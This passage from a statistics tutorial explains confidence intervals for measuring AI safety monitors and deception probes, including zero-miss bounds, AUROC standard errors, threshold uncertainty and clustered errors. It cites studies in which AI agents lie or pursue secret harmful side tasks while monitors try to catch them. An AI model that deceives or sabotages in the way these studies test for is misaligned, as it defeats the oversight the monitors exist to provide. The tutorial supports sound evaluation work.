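The problem arises because the standard error is calculated from the observed rate. A lucky sample makes the monitor look better than it is and also makes the standard error too small, so the interval is both too high and too narrow.

### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval* uses the same bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. It contains every possible true rate θ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. For example, if the true detection rate were 80%, the standard error for 20 trials would be 8.9 points. The observed 95% would be 1.7 standard errors away, so 80% belongs in the interval. At a true rate of 75% the distance would be 2.1 standard errors, so 75% does not. Solving for the limits, with x successes in n trials and z = 1.96, gives

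centre = (x + z²/2)/(n + z²)

margin = z/(n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4).

The centre of the interval is the success rate the researcher would have observed with about 1.92 more successes and 1.92 more failures. For 19 successes in 20 trials, the centre is 20.92/23.84, or 87.7%, and the margin is 11.4 percentage points.

Anglin prefers a simpler version, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures and then applies the usual formula. It is easy to calculate by hand, but it can still extend below 0% or above 100%. For 19 successes out of 20, it runs from 74.3% to 100.7%.

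The *Clopper-Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, replaces the bell curve with the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of successes. Its lower limit is the true rate at which x or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software can find both limits from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a fraction q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the limits are

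lower = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)

upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x).

When every trial succeeds, the upper limit is 100%, and when every trial fails, the lower limit is 0%.

The third option is Bayesian. The researcher starts by treating every true rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*) and updates this on the data. The result, called the posterior, is a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%:

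lower = B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1)

upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1).

This *Beta interval* is a credible interval rather than a confidence interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals this way.

| Method | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
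| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The lower limit matters most for a detection rate because it shows how bad the monitor could plausibly be. For 19 of 20, the three better methods give a lower limit of 75% or 76%, about nine points below that of the normal approximation. A reader who trusted the normal approximation would conclude that the monitor misses at most about 15% of sabotage, when the data are compatible with a miss rate of nearly 25%.

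All three take one or two lines of code with SciPy, a standard Python library.

### Choosing between them

No simple method has exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that this is because the number of successes must be a whole number. Twenty trials have only 21 possible results, and so only 21 possible intervals, and coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses the end of one of them. A researcher therefore has to choose between a method with at least 95% coverage at every true rate and one whose coverage averages about 95%.

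Clopper-Pearson intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage, but they are wider than necessary for most true rates. Wilson and Beta intervals are narrower, but their coverage is sometimes below 95%. For example, if the true detection rate is 99.2%, a team with 20 positive examples has an 85% chance of seeing no misses and a 14% chance of seeing one. The Wilson interval for 19 detections out of 20 ends at 99.1%, so Wilson intervals contain the true rate only when there are no misses, which gives them 85% coverage. Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate in both cases, which gives them 99% coverage.

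*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that many statisticians regard Clopper-Pearson as the "gold standard", while others consider it too conservative and recommend Wilson for small samples. Wilson seems the better default for a typical research result. Clopper-Pearson makes more sense when someone needs a guaranteed bound to decide, for example, whether a monitor's miss rate is low enough for deployment.

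### How the methods perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated several kinds of interval for every dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy, which is its coverage. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, coverage varied by about 0.1 points.

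With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Their coverage was worse on smaller datasets, and the bootstrap also performed badly. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% coverage at every dataset size, and they were narrower on average than normal-approximation intervals with the same coverage.

The simulation favours the Beta interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees an average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true accuracies drawn from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide for small datasets, but this problem shrank quickly as the datasets grew.

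Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, chose true pass rates closer to the extremes. The 12 rates ranged from 2% to 98%, and eight of them were at most 10% or at least 80%. With 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of rate and sample size, the coverage of the 95% intervals was:

| Method | 15 examples | 30 | 50 | 100 | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
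| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Basic bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

The worst coverage figures are so low because samples with no failures produced intervals with no width. If a model passes 98% of the time, 74% of samples of 15 contain no failures. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never fell below 95.0%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average. The *Jeffreys interval*, a Bayesian method with a slightly different prior, did about as well as Wilson. Arawjo recommends Wilson partly to avoid mixing Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods, and his software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples.

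Some researchers replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which is meant for small samples. This raised average coverage only from 82.6% to 83.7%. When the standard error is zero, the larger number doesn't widen the interval at all, because the product is still zero.

The bootstrap fails for a similar reason. If the original sample has no failures, neither does any resample, so every resample gives the same result. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 examples. Anglin found the same weakness and suggests adding one artificial success and one artificial failure to the data before resampling. In her simulations, this raised coverage to about 95% or more. This correction is most useful for measures such as the F1 score, which have no Wilson formula.

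The normal approximation did better on real data. Arawjo drew small random samples from the results of large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth. Coverage was only 84.9% with 15 examples but reached 94.9% with 100. The intervals were also wider than in the simulations, which suggests that fewer of the real scores were close to 0% or 100%. The simulated results are probably the better guide for safety monitors, since a monitor worth deploying should have a very low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate.

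### The case for the normal approximation

Miller recommends the normal approximation for language-model benchmarks. He argues that the central limit theorem holds for any score with finite variance if there are many questions. The normal approximation therefore works for scores between 0 and 1, such as partial credit, whereas Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals only work for yes-or-no results. The normal approximation also extends to related questions and to comparisons between models. If two papers each report a score and a standard error, a reader can use them to test the difference without seeing the data. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages.

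Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse for large datasets and much better for small ones, so researchers don't need to work out first whether a dataset is large enough. They decline to name a cutoff because it would depend too much on the context. They also point out that researchers often divide large benchmarks into small categories. FrontierMath, for example, has about 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. An error bar for one category has to reflect the number of questions in that category.

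The intervals for an observed accuracy of 95% show how the disagreement fades:

| Examples | Errors | Normal approximation | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 500 | 25 | 93.1% to 96.9% | 92.7% to 96.6% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 94.0% to 96.0% | 94.0% to 95.9% |

How closely the usual formula matches the Wilson interval depends on the number of successes or failures, whichever is smaller. With about 25 of the rarer outcome, the limits from the two methods differ by roughly a fifth of the margin of error or less, which will rarely change a conclusion. Getting 25 failures takes 100 examples at an accuracy of 75%, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%. The 400 harmless transcripts in the example above are not enough, because they produced only two false alarms. The Wilson interval for that false-alarm rate is 0.1% to 1.8%, so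 the true rate could be 50% higher than the usual formula's upper limit of 1.2%.

For yes-or-no results, the reply to Miller is convincing. Wilson intervals take no extra work, and using them every time avoids having to decide what counts as a large sample. But in the invented truthfulness benchmark, where the probe labelled 408 of 480 rows correctly, switching to Wilson only changes the interval from 81.8%–88.2% to 81.5%–87.9%. Both intervals treat the four rows of each question as independent, which can cause a much larger error.

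### When a monitor makes no mistakes

Suppose a monitor catches all 60 attacks in a test. Its observed miss rate is 0%, but its true miss rate could be higher. If the true rate is m, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. A monitor that misses 1% of attacks would therefore get a perfect score 55% of the time, while one that misses 5% would do so only 4.6% of the time.

The upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of exactly 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for n trials without a failure:

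upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 trials, this is 4.9%, so the researcher can report with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 4.9% of such attacks.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. Taking logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − m) = −3.0. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is approximately −m, so m is approximately 3/n. With 60 trials, the shortcut gives 5%.

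This bound is *one-sided*, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, because a miss rate cannot be below zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval described earlier is *two-sided* and allows a 2.5% risk at each end. Its upper limit after 60 trials without a miss is 1 − 0.025^(1/60), or 6.0%. Both figures are valid, but a paper should specify which one it reports. The one-sided bound suits a claim that the miss rate is below some level, if the researchers planned to make that kind of claim before seeing the results. The two-sided interval is easier to compare with intervals for other monitors that made mistakes.

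Missing one of the 60 attacks would have raised the one-sided bound only from 4.9% to 7.7%. The 4.9% bound is valid only if the developers froze the monitor before running a single set of fresh trials. A team can't use it after rerunning the test until the monitor gets a perfect score, or after fixing the monitor following each miss and retesting it on the same attacks.

### Why the number of trials matters

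When an evaluation finds no failures, the observed failure rate is 0% regardless of how many trials were run. The true failure rates that this result rules out depend only on the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Exact one-sided upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because nobody in a small trial had a bad reaction, and mention the same risk for diagnostic tests with no false negatives, which are the medical equivalent of a monitor with no misses. But they also show that a very small trial can support a modest claim. Up to 31% of patients who receive initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin are expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven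 patients take an additional protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. (The exact bound is 28%.)

However, an upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes a rule under which companies use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in the original trials. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a test in which a monitor catches all 60 attacks is too small to rule out a miss rate just below 5%, but the actual rate may be lower.

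*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how strongly a result without failures favours one failure rate over another. If a model produces no harmful outputs in response to 520 prompts, that result is about 14 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely distinguishes those two rates. A set of 520 prompts can therefore be a good test for common failures but a nearly useless one for rare failures, even though the best possible result is the same for both.

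Researchers also need to define what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each. In Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts per challenge varied from 5 to 30. For a claim about new tasks, the n in the formula must be the number of independently chosen tasks, not the number of attempts.

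Some reports give only "0%", without the number of trials. The same audit notes that this figure doesn't even establish that there were no failures, since the developer may have rounded it. Two failures in 500 trials is 0.4%, which rounds to 0%. A report of "0 of 60" is just as short and lets readers calculate the bound themselves.

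## Error bars for AUROC and for detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Most papers on probes report an AUROC, a detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, or both. The Wilson interval doesn't suit either metric. AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher, and these pairs aren't independent because each example appears in many of them. The detection rate depends on a threshold that researchers have to estimate from a limited number of negative examples.

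### Why AUROC is not an average over rows

A test with 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues contains 17 × 41 = 697 pairs of an honest and a deceptive dialogue. If the deceptive one scores higher in 93% of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Treating the 697 pairs as independent trials would give a standard error of 0.010, which is far too small. Each honest dialogue appears in 41 pairs, so one that scores above every deceptive dialogue lowers the AUROC by 1/17, or 0.059. A deceptive dialogue that scores below every honest one lowers it by 1/41, or 0.024.

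The variance has roughly one part for each class:

Var(AUROC) ≈ V₊/n₊ + V₋/n₋,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative rows. V₊ is large when some positives outscore nearly all the negatives and others outscore only a few. V₋ is the equivalent for the negatives. Adding positives reduces only the first part and adding negatives only the second, so the smaller class usually limits the precision.

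For example, suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width. With 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.93 is 0.036. Increasing the number of deceptive dialogues from 41 to 4,100 would only reduce it to 0.029, the same reduction as adding 17 honest dialogues to the original set.

### The Hanley–McNeil formula

In 1982 Hanley and McNeil published a formula that needs only the AUROC, A, and the two class sizes:

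SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that a random positive outscores two random negatives. If the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, these are

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.93, n₊ = 41 and n₋ = 17, Q₁ is 0.869 and Q₂ is 0.896. The numerator is 0.737, and dividing it by n₊n₋ = 697 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.033.

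The formula is a good approximation, but its result depends on which class counts as positive, because the exponential assumption makes the positive scores more spread out than the negative ones. If the honest dialogues were the positives, the standard error would be 0.045. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) describes a variant by Newcombe that avoids this dependence. It replaces both class sizes in the numerator with their average and divides by (n₊ − 1)(n₋ − 1), which gives 0.041 either way.

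The Hanley–McNeil formula is most useful for checking published results, because it doesn't require access to the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) tested deception probes on 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. One probe had an AUROC of 0.818, with a bootstrap interval of 0.70 to 0.93. The formula gives the same interval to two decimal places.

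### What 17 honest dialogues can show

In 2026 a researcher repeated part of a lie-detection study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, using smaller language models. Apollo's roleplaying dataset has 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues in which a model plays a character with a reason to lie. The researcher first tried single train-test splits, with about 17 honest dialogues in the test set, and the AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed.

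The Hanley–McNeil formula predicts about this much variation from the small test set alone, so the spread doesn't necessarily mean the probe is unstable. With a standard error of 0.033, seven or eight independent tests of equally good probes would typically span about 0.09. The comparison is rough because the splits drew on the same 287 dialogues and each used a newly trained probe. Someone who ran only one seed could have honestly reported either 0.88 or 0.97.

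The researcher then switched to five-fold cross-validation, which tests on all 84 honest dialogues, and got 0.9365 with an 8-billion-parameter model. This was just below the 0.94 that he or she had set in advance as the minimum acceptable result. For a frozen probe with this AUROC and these class sizes, the standard error would be 0.014, four times the shortfall of 0.0035. The data could not show whether the probe met the standard. (Cross-validation adds further uncertainty, which needs its own treatment.)

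### DeLong's method

DeLong and colleagues' method, from 1988, estimates V₊ and V₋ from the scores themselves, so it needs no assumption about their distribution. For each positive row, the researcher calculates the share of negatives that it outscores. For each negative row, the researcher calculates the share of positives that outscore it. Ties count as half. The average of either set of shares is the AUROC, and the squared standard error is

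SE² = S₊/n₊ + S₋/n₋,

where S₊ and S₋ are the sample variances of the two sets of shares.

In the earlier example, three lies have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two lies outscore all three honest answers, and the third outscores two of them, so the shares are 1, 1 and 2/3. The shares for the honest answers are 2/3, 1 and 1. Each set has a variance of 0.037, so the standard error is √(0.037/3 + 0.037/3) = 0.16. With a standard error this large, an AUROC of 0.89 from six answers is compatible with a wide range of true values.

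### Intervals for values near 1

When an AUROC is near 1, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors can give an interval that extends above 1, just as it can extend above 100% for a rate near 100%. For example, with 41 positives and 17 negatives, an AUROC of 0.98 has a Hanley–McNeil standard error of 0.017, and the interval runs from 0.948 to 1.012.

The usual solution is to calculate the interval on the *logit* scale, which stretches out the values near 0 and 1. The researcher converts the AUROC, A, to L = ln(A/(1 − A)). The standard error of L is SE/(A(1 − A)), where SE is the standard error of A, so the interval for L is L ± 1.96 × SE/(A(1 − A)). The researcher then converts each limit x back to an AUROC with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

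| AUROC | Ordinary interval | Logit interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.866 to 0.994 | 0.833 to 0.973 |
| 0.98 | 0.948 to 1.012 | 0.904 to 0.996 |

The logit interval stays below 1 and extends further down, where there is more room for error. Here the lower limit drops by three or four points, which matters for a safety claim.

### The bootstrap, stratified by class

To get a bootstrap interval for the AUROC on the 58 dialogues, the researcher draws 41 deceptive dialogues with replacement from the original 41, and 17 honest ones from the original 17. The researcher calculates the AUROC of this resample, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Drawing from each class separately (*stratifying*) keeps the class sizes fixed. Without stratifying, a resample might have 10 honest dialogues, or 24. If a dataset had three positives among 100 rows, about 5% of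 unstratified resamples would contain no positives, and their AUROC would be undefined.

The warning against bootstrap intervals for small-sample averages applies partly to AUROC. The main reason for the warning is that a sample with no failures gives an interval of zero width. The same happens with AUROC when every positive outscores every negative, because every resample then also has an AUROC of 1. If the true AUROC is 0.99 and scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, this happens in about one in six tests with 41 positives and 17 negatives. When the classes overlap, the bootstrap has some advantages, since its limits cannot exceed 1 and can lie at different distances from the estimate.

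Bajwa and Poesio's results include three intervals of this kind, printed as "1.000 [1.00,1.00]". The test set had about 61 facts, each in an honest and a deceptive version. DeLong's method doesn't help, because its standard error is also zero. A logit transform doesn't help either, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

A simple lower bound is still available. The researcher pairs negatives with positives at random, using no row twice, until the smaller class runs out. If the rows are independent, the comparisons are too, and in each one the positive scores higher with probability equal to the true AUROC. Under perfect separation the positive scores higher every time, so the bound for zero failures applies, with n equal to the size of the smaller class. With 61 comparisons, the true AUROC is above 0.952 with 95% confidence. The bound is cautious because it ignores most of the possible pairs,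 and it is only approximate for this test because each fact appears in both classes. Reporting "1.000, at least 0.95" is still much more informative than reporting an interval from 1 to 1.

### How well the intervals perform

DeLong's standard error, combined with the logit scale, has the best evidence. In simulations, *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found coverage quite close to 95% in all cases, with total samples as small as 63. The 58-dialogue test is about that size, although its classes are less balanced. Precise estimates need larger samples. If the true AUROC is 0.9, a study needs 412 examples, half of them positive, to have an 80% chance of a lower limit above 0.85.

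Evidence about the bootstrap is more mixed. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) studies tests with imperfect labels and bootstraps AUROC estimates that rely on a statistical model of the scores. Coverage was generally good when the model suited the data, but noticeably too low in one setting where it didn't, because resampling does not correct a biased estimate.

For the same reason, none of these intervals is valid for an AUROC measured on a probe's own training rows. *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020) simulated prediction models tested on their training data. Intervals that corrected for the resulting optimism had clearly better coverage than DeLong or plain bootstrap intervals.

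DeLong's method on the logit scale therefore seems the best default for a frozen probe with independent rows. The bootstrap is easier to adapt when rows belong to groups, because the researcher can resample whole groups.

### Pooled and fold-averaged AUROC

Cross-validation allows two ways of calculating an AUROC. A *pooled* AUROC combines all the out-of-fold scores and compares every positive with every negative. A *fold-averaged* AUROC compares positives with negatives only within each fold, then averages the results. In the invented truthfulness benchmark, each of the ten folds has 24 true and 24 false rows, so the fold-averaged version uses 5,760 pairs and the pooled version uses 57,600.

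The extra pairs compare scores from different probes, which may not be on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives a true row 0.6 and a false row 0.4, while the probe for another fold gives a true row 0.3 and a false row 0.1. Each probe ranks its own rows perfectly, so the fold-averaged AUROC is 1. The pooled AUROC is 0.75, because the true row at 0.3 scores below the false row at 0.4.

Pooling can also push a useless probe's AUROC far below 0.5. If a researcher holds out one row at a time, a probe that has learned only the share of positives gets a pooled AUROC of 0, for the same reason that always predicting the more common training label gives 0% accuracy on a balanced dataset. Using folds with the same mix of labels prevents this.

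A deployed monitor would use a single probe, so the fold-averaged AUROC usually matches the claim better than the pooled AUROC. The average is unstable when folds contain only one or two positives, and undefined when any fold contains none. In either case, using fewer folds is better than pooling. A large gap between the averaged and pooled AUROC suggests that the probes' scores are on different scales, which would also make a single threshold for all the folds misleading.

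### How uncertain a threshold can be

Suppose researchers want a false-alarm rate of about 1% and have 100 negative examples. They set the threshold at the highest of the 100 scores, so the monitor flags only examples that score above it. The true false-alarm rate is the share of all such negatives that would score above the threshold. It exceeds q only if none of the 100 examples came from the top-scoring fraction q of all negatives, which has probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. The true false-alarm rate is therefore 1% on average, but its 95% range runs from 0.03% to 3.6%.

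If the threshold is the k-th highest score among n negatives, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This holds for any continuous score distribution, provided the negatives are independent.

The effect on the detection rate can be even larger. For example, if a probe has an AUROC of 0.93 and its scores for positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width, it would detect 41% of positives at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. The table shows 95% ranges for its actual performance with an estimated threshold.

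| Negatives used | Threshold | True false-alarm rate | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.6% | 8% to 61% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% | 31% to 49% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% | 38% to 43% |

These ranges don't include uncertainty from the number of positives. If the researchers then observed 41 detections among 100 positives, the Wilson interval would be 32% to 51%. That interval is fair for the detection rate at the threshold they used, but it would be misleading for "detection at a 1% false-alarm rate", because it assumes the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

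A 1% false-alarm target makes little sense with fewer than 100 negatives, since one false alarm is already more than 1%. Bajwa and Poesio sensibly print "n/a" for test sets this small. A researcher who sets the threshold at the highest negative score needs 299 negatives to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%.

Tied scores can also produce a detection rate of zero just because of where the false-alarm limit falls. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with language models that score each step of an AI agent's work from 0 to 100 for suspicion. One model gave the maximum score to 1.03% of 43,846 harmless steps. Even flagging only the steps that scored 100 would have exceeded the 1% false-alarm limit, so no threshold was possible and the model's detection rate at that limit was zero. With about a dozen fewer maximum scores on harmless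 steps, a threshold of 100 would have met the limit.

### Carrying threshold uncertainty into the detection rate

The *ROC curve* plots the detection rate D against the false-alarm rate F at every possible threshold. If s is the slope of the curve at the chosen point, the variance of the estimated detection rate is approximately

Var(D) ≈ D(1 − D)/n₊ + s² × F(1 − F)/n₋.

The first part comes from the limited number of positives, and the second from the threshold. ROC curves are often steep at low false-alarm rates. For the probe in the table, the slope at 1% is about 15, so an error of 0.1 points in the false-alarm rate changes the detection rate by about 1.5 points. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, the standard error is 4.9 points from the positives and 4.6 points from the threshold, or 6.7 points combined. Including the threshold error therefore widens the 95% margin from about 10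 points to 13.

The slope is hard to estimate from a small sample, so a bootstrap is usually more practical:

1. Resample the negatives and set a new threshold using the original rule.
2. Resample the positives and calculate the share that score above the new threshold.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the detection rates.

Holding the threshold fixed in the first step would leave out the uncertainty the method is meant to capture. *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) includes simulations, with 30 or 60 examples per class, designed to confirm that the Wilson interval is inadequate for this purpose compared with the bootstrap.

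The bootstrap is also unreliable when the threshold is the highest of 100 scores. 63% of resamples include that score and so have the same threshold, and the rest have a lower one. No resample can have a higher threshold, although a new set of negatives easily could. The Beta distribution is more reliable in this case. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem when they bootstrapped the result of picking the best of 100 seeds, because the same seed kept coming out best. They smoothed the data before resampling so that the resampled values could differ from the originals.

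### Why the threshold needs separate data

A researcher who uses the test negatives to set the threshold chooses the false-alarm rate on those examples, so it is a biased estimate of the rate on new ones. If the threshold is the highest score among 100 negatives, the monitor has no false alarms on them, but its average false-alarm rate on new negatives is about 1%. The bias is small when the rule for choosing the threshold is fixed in advance and there are many negatives. It grows if the researcher tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best combination of detections and false alarms.

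The alternative is to set the threshold on one group of examples and test it, unchanged, on another. The false-alarm rate and the detection rate are then proportions, and each can have a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval. These intervals describe performance at that particular threshold, which a company might use in deployment. A claim about the probe's detection rate at a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% still has to include the uncertainty in the threshold.

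*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes for harmful requests on five language models. Schwarz set each threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful requests, aiming to detect 95%. By the Beta calculation, the true detection rate of such a threshold could be from about 89% to 98%. The five probes detected between 94.4% and 97.8% of 320 other harmful requests.

Separate test data can also reveal failures that an in-sample threshold would hide. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data and then measured false alarms on several new kinds of traffic. One probe design flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long ones. If they had reset the threshold for each test set, the false-alarm rate would have looked fine on both. (How well probes transfer to new kinds of data is a larger subject than thresholds.)

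Splitting the data makes small datasets even smaller. With only 100 negatives, splitting them in half rules out a target false-alarm rate of 1%. A researcher could then choose a higher target or collect more negatives, which are usually easier to find than examples of sabotage or lying.

### What recent probe papers do

Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to an interval that reflects variation in both the test data and the training data. They trained probes on up to 153,000 examples of honest and false statements and tested them on AI agents, some of which had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. To measure how much additional training data helps, they drew ten random training samples of each smaller size for their main model. In each of 1,000 bootstrap rounds, they resampled the test episodes (complete runs of an agent), then resampled the training samples and averaged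 the AUROCs of the corresponding probes.

This works only if there are several draws to resample. For two other models, the team drew the samples of 15,000 and 39,000 rows just once, so those intervals, like most of the paper's other AUROC intervals, reflect only variation among the test episodes. The episodes came from only 14 scenarios, with 50 episodes in each, so resampling episodes shows how results would vary in the same scenarios, not in new ones.

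Schwarz resampled whole pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.701 on 70 pairs, his interval was 0.648 to 0.761. The Hanley–McNeil formula, which assumes that the two classes are unrelated, would give about 0.61 to 0.79. The narrower interval makes sense because a shared topic tends to move both scores in the same direction and so affects their ranking less. He also estimated errors with thresholds refitted in cross-validation, and states that the intervals for those errors leave out variation from new folds or refitting.

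| Study | What the main intervals reflect | Source of the threshold | Interval for detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Test episodes, plus training samples in one experiment | Test negatives | Bootstrap over episodes |
| Schwarz | Test requests, with pairs kept together | Separate harmful requests | Clopper-Pearson |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Test examples | Test negatives | None |
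| Kramár and colleagues | Choice of seed, for probes | Separate validation data | None for individual rates |

The missing intervals matter most where detection is poor. Bajwa and Poesio report results for five probes on a roleplaying test with 371 honest and 371 deceptive examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes' detection rates range from 0.011 to 0.078, or from 4 to 29 detected lies. Each probe's threshold depends on the three or four highest-scoring honest examples.

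Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on very few positives and many negatives, a situation that monitors for rare misbehaviour are likely to face. With one to ten positive training examples, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the AUROC of their best probes by 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty, compared with balanced training data. They repeated the experiments with five or ten seeds, each of which reshuffled the data splits, so the spread across seeds reflects the choice of training examples as well as randomness in training. Including both is valuable when a probe learns from only three positives.

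But they could measure this only because they had plenty of other positives, and their test sets contained equal numbers of both classes. A developer who had found just three real cases of sabotage could train a probe on them but would have none left for testing. Even if the developer put all three in a test set with 1,000 negatives, an AUROC of 0.93 would have a Hanley–McNeil standard error of 0.10, and it would still be 0.10 with a million negatives.

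## Computing error bars when several answers share a question

Keeping all the rows of a question on one side of the split prevents leakage, but test rows from the same question are still related. If a question in the invented truthfulness benchmark is hard for the frozen probe, the probe may get two or three of the question's four options wrong. The binomial formula treats the rows as independent. A *clustered standard error* accounts for the relation between them, and can be computed from just the row results and a column of question numbers.

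### The variance of a sum

Let sᵢ be 1 if the probe labels row i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy s̄ is the sum of these values divided by n. The variance of the sum is

Var(s₁ + … + sₙ) = Σ Var(sᵢ) + Σ Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where the last part runs over every ordered pair of different rows. The binomial formula drops all the covariances. The clustered formula drops only those between rows of different questions, and estimates the rest from the data:

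SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

The sum here covers pairs of different rows from the same question. This is the version that Miller recommends for language-model benchmarks. It is the same as adding up the deviations sᵢ − s̄ within each question to get a total D, then calculating

SE² = (1/n²) Σ D².

The formula allows any pattern of correlation within a question, but it assumes that different questions are independent.

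There is also a shortcut. Suppose every question has m rows, every row has variance σ², and any two rows of a question have correlation ρ, the *intra-question correlation*. The total for one question then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The variance of the accuracy is therefore

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets shows how much the binomial formula understates the variance. Survey statisticians call it the *design effect*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces the term to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated rows that would be equally informative.

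Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large, because it is multiplied by m − 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on 14 scenarios with 50 episodes each. If two episodes of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the factor would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the 700 episodes would give as much information as about 119 independent ones.

### The invented benchmark, worked through

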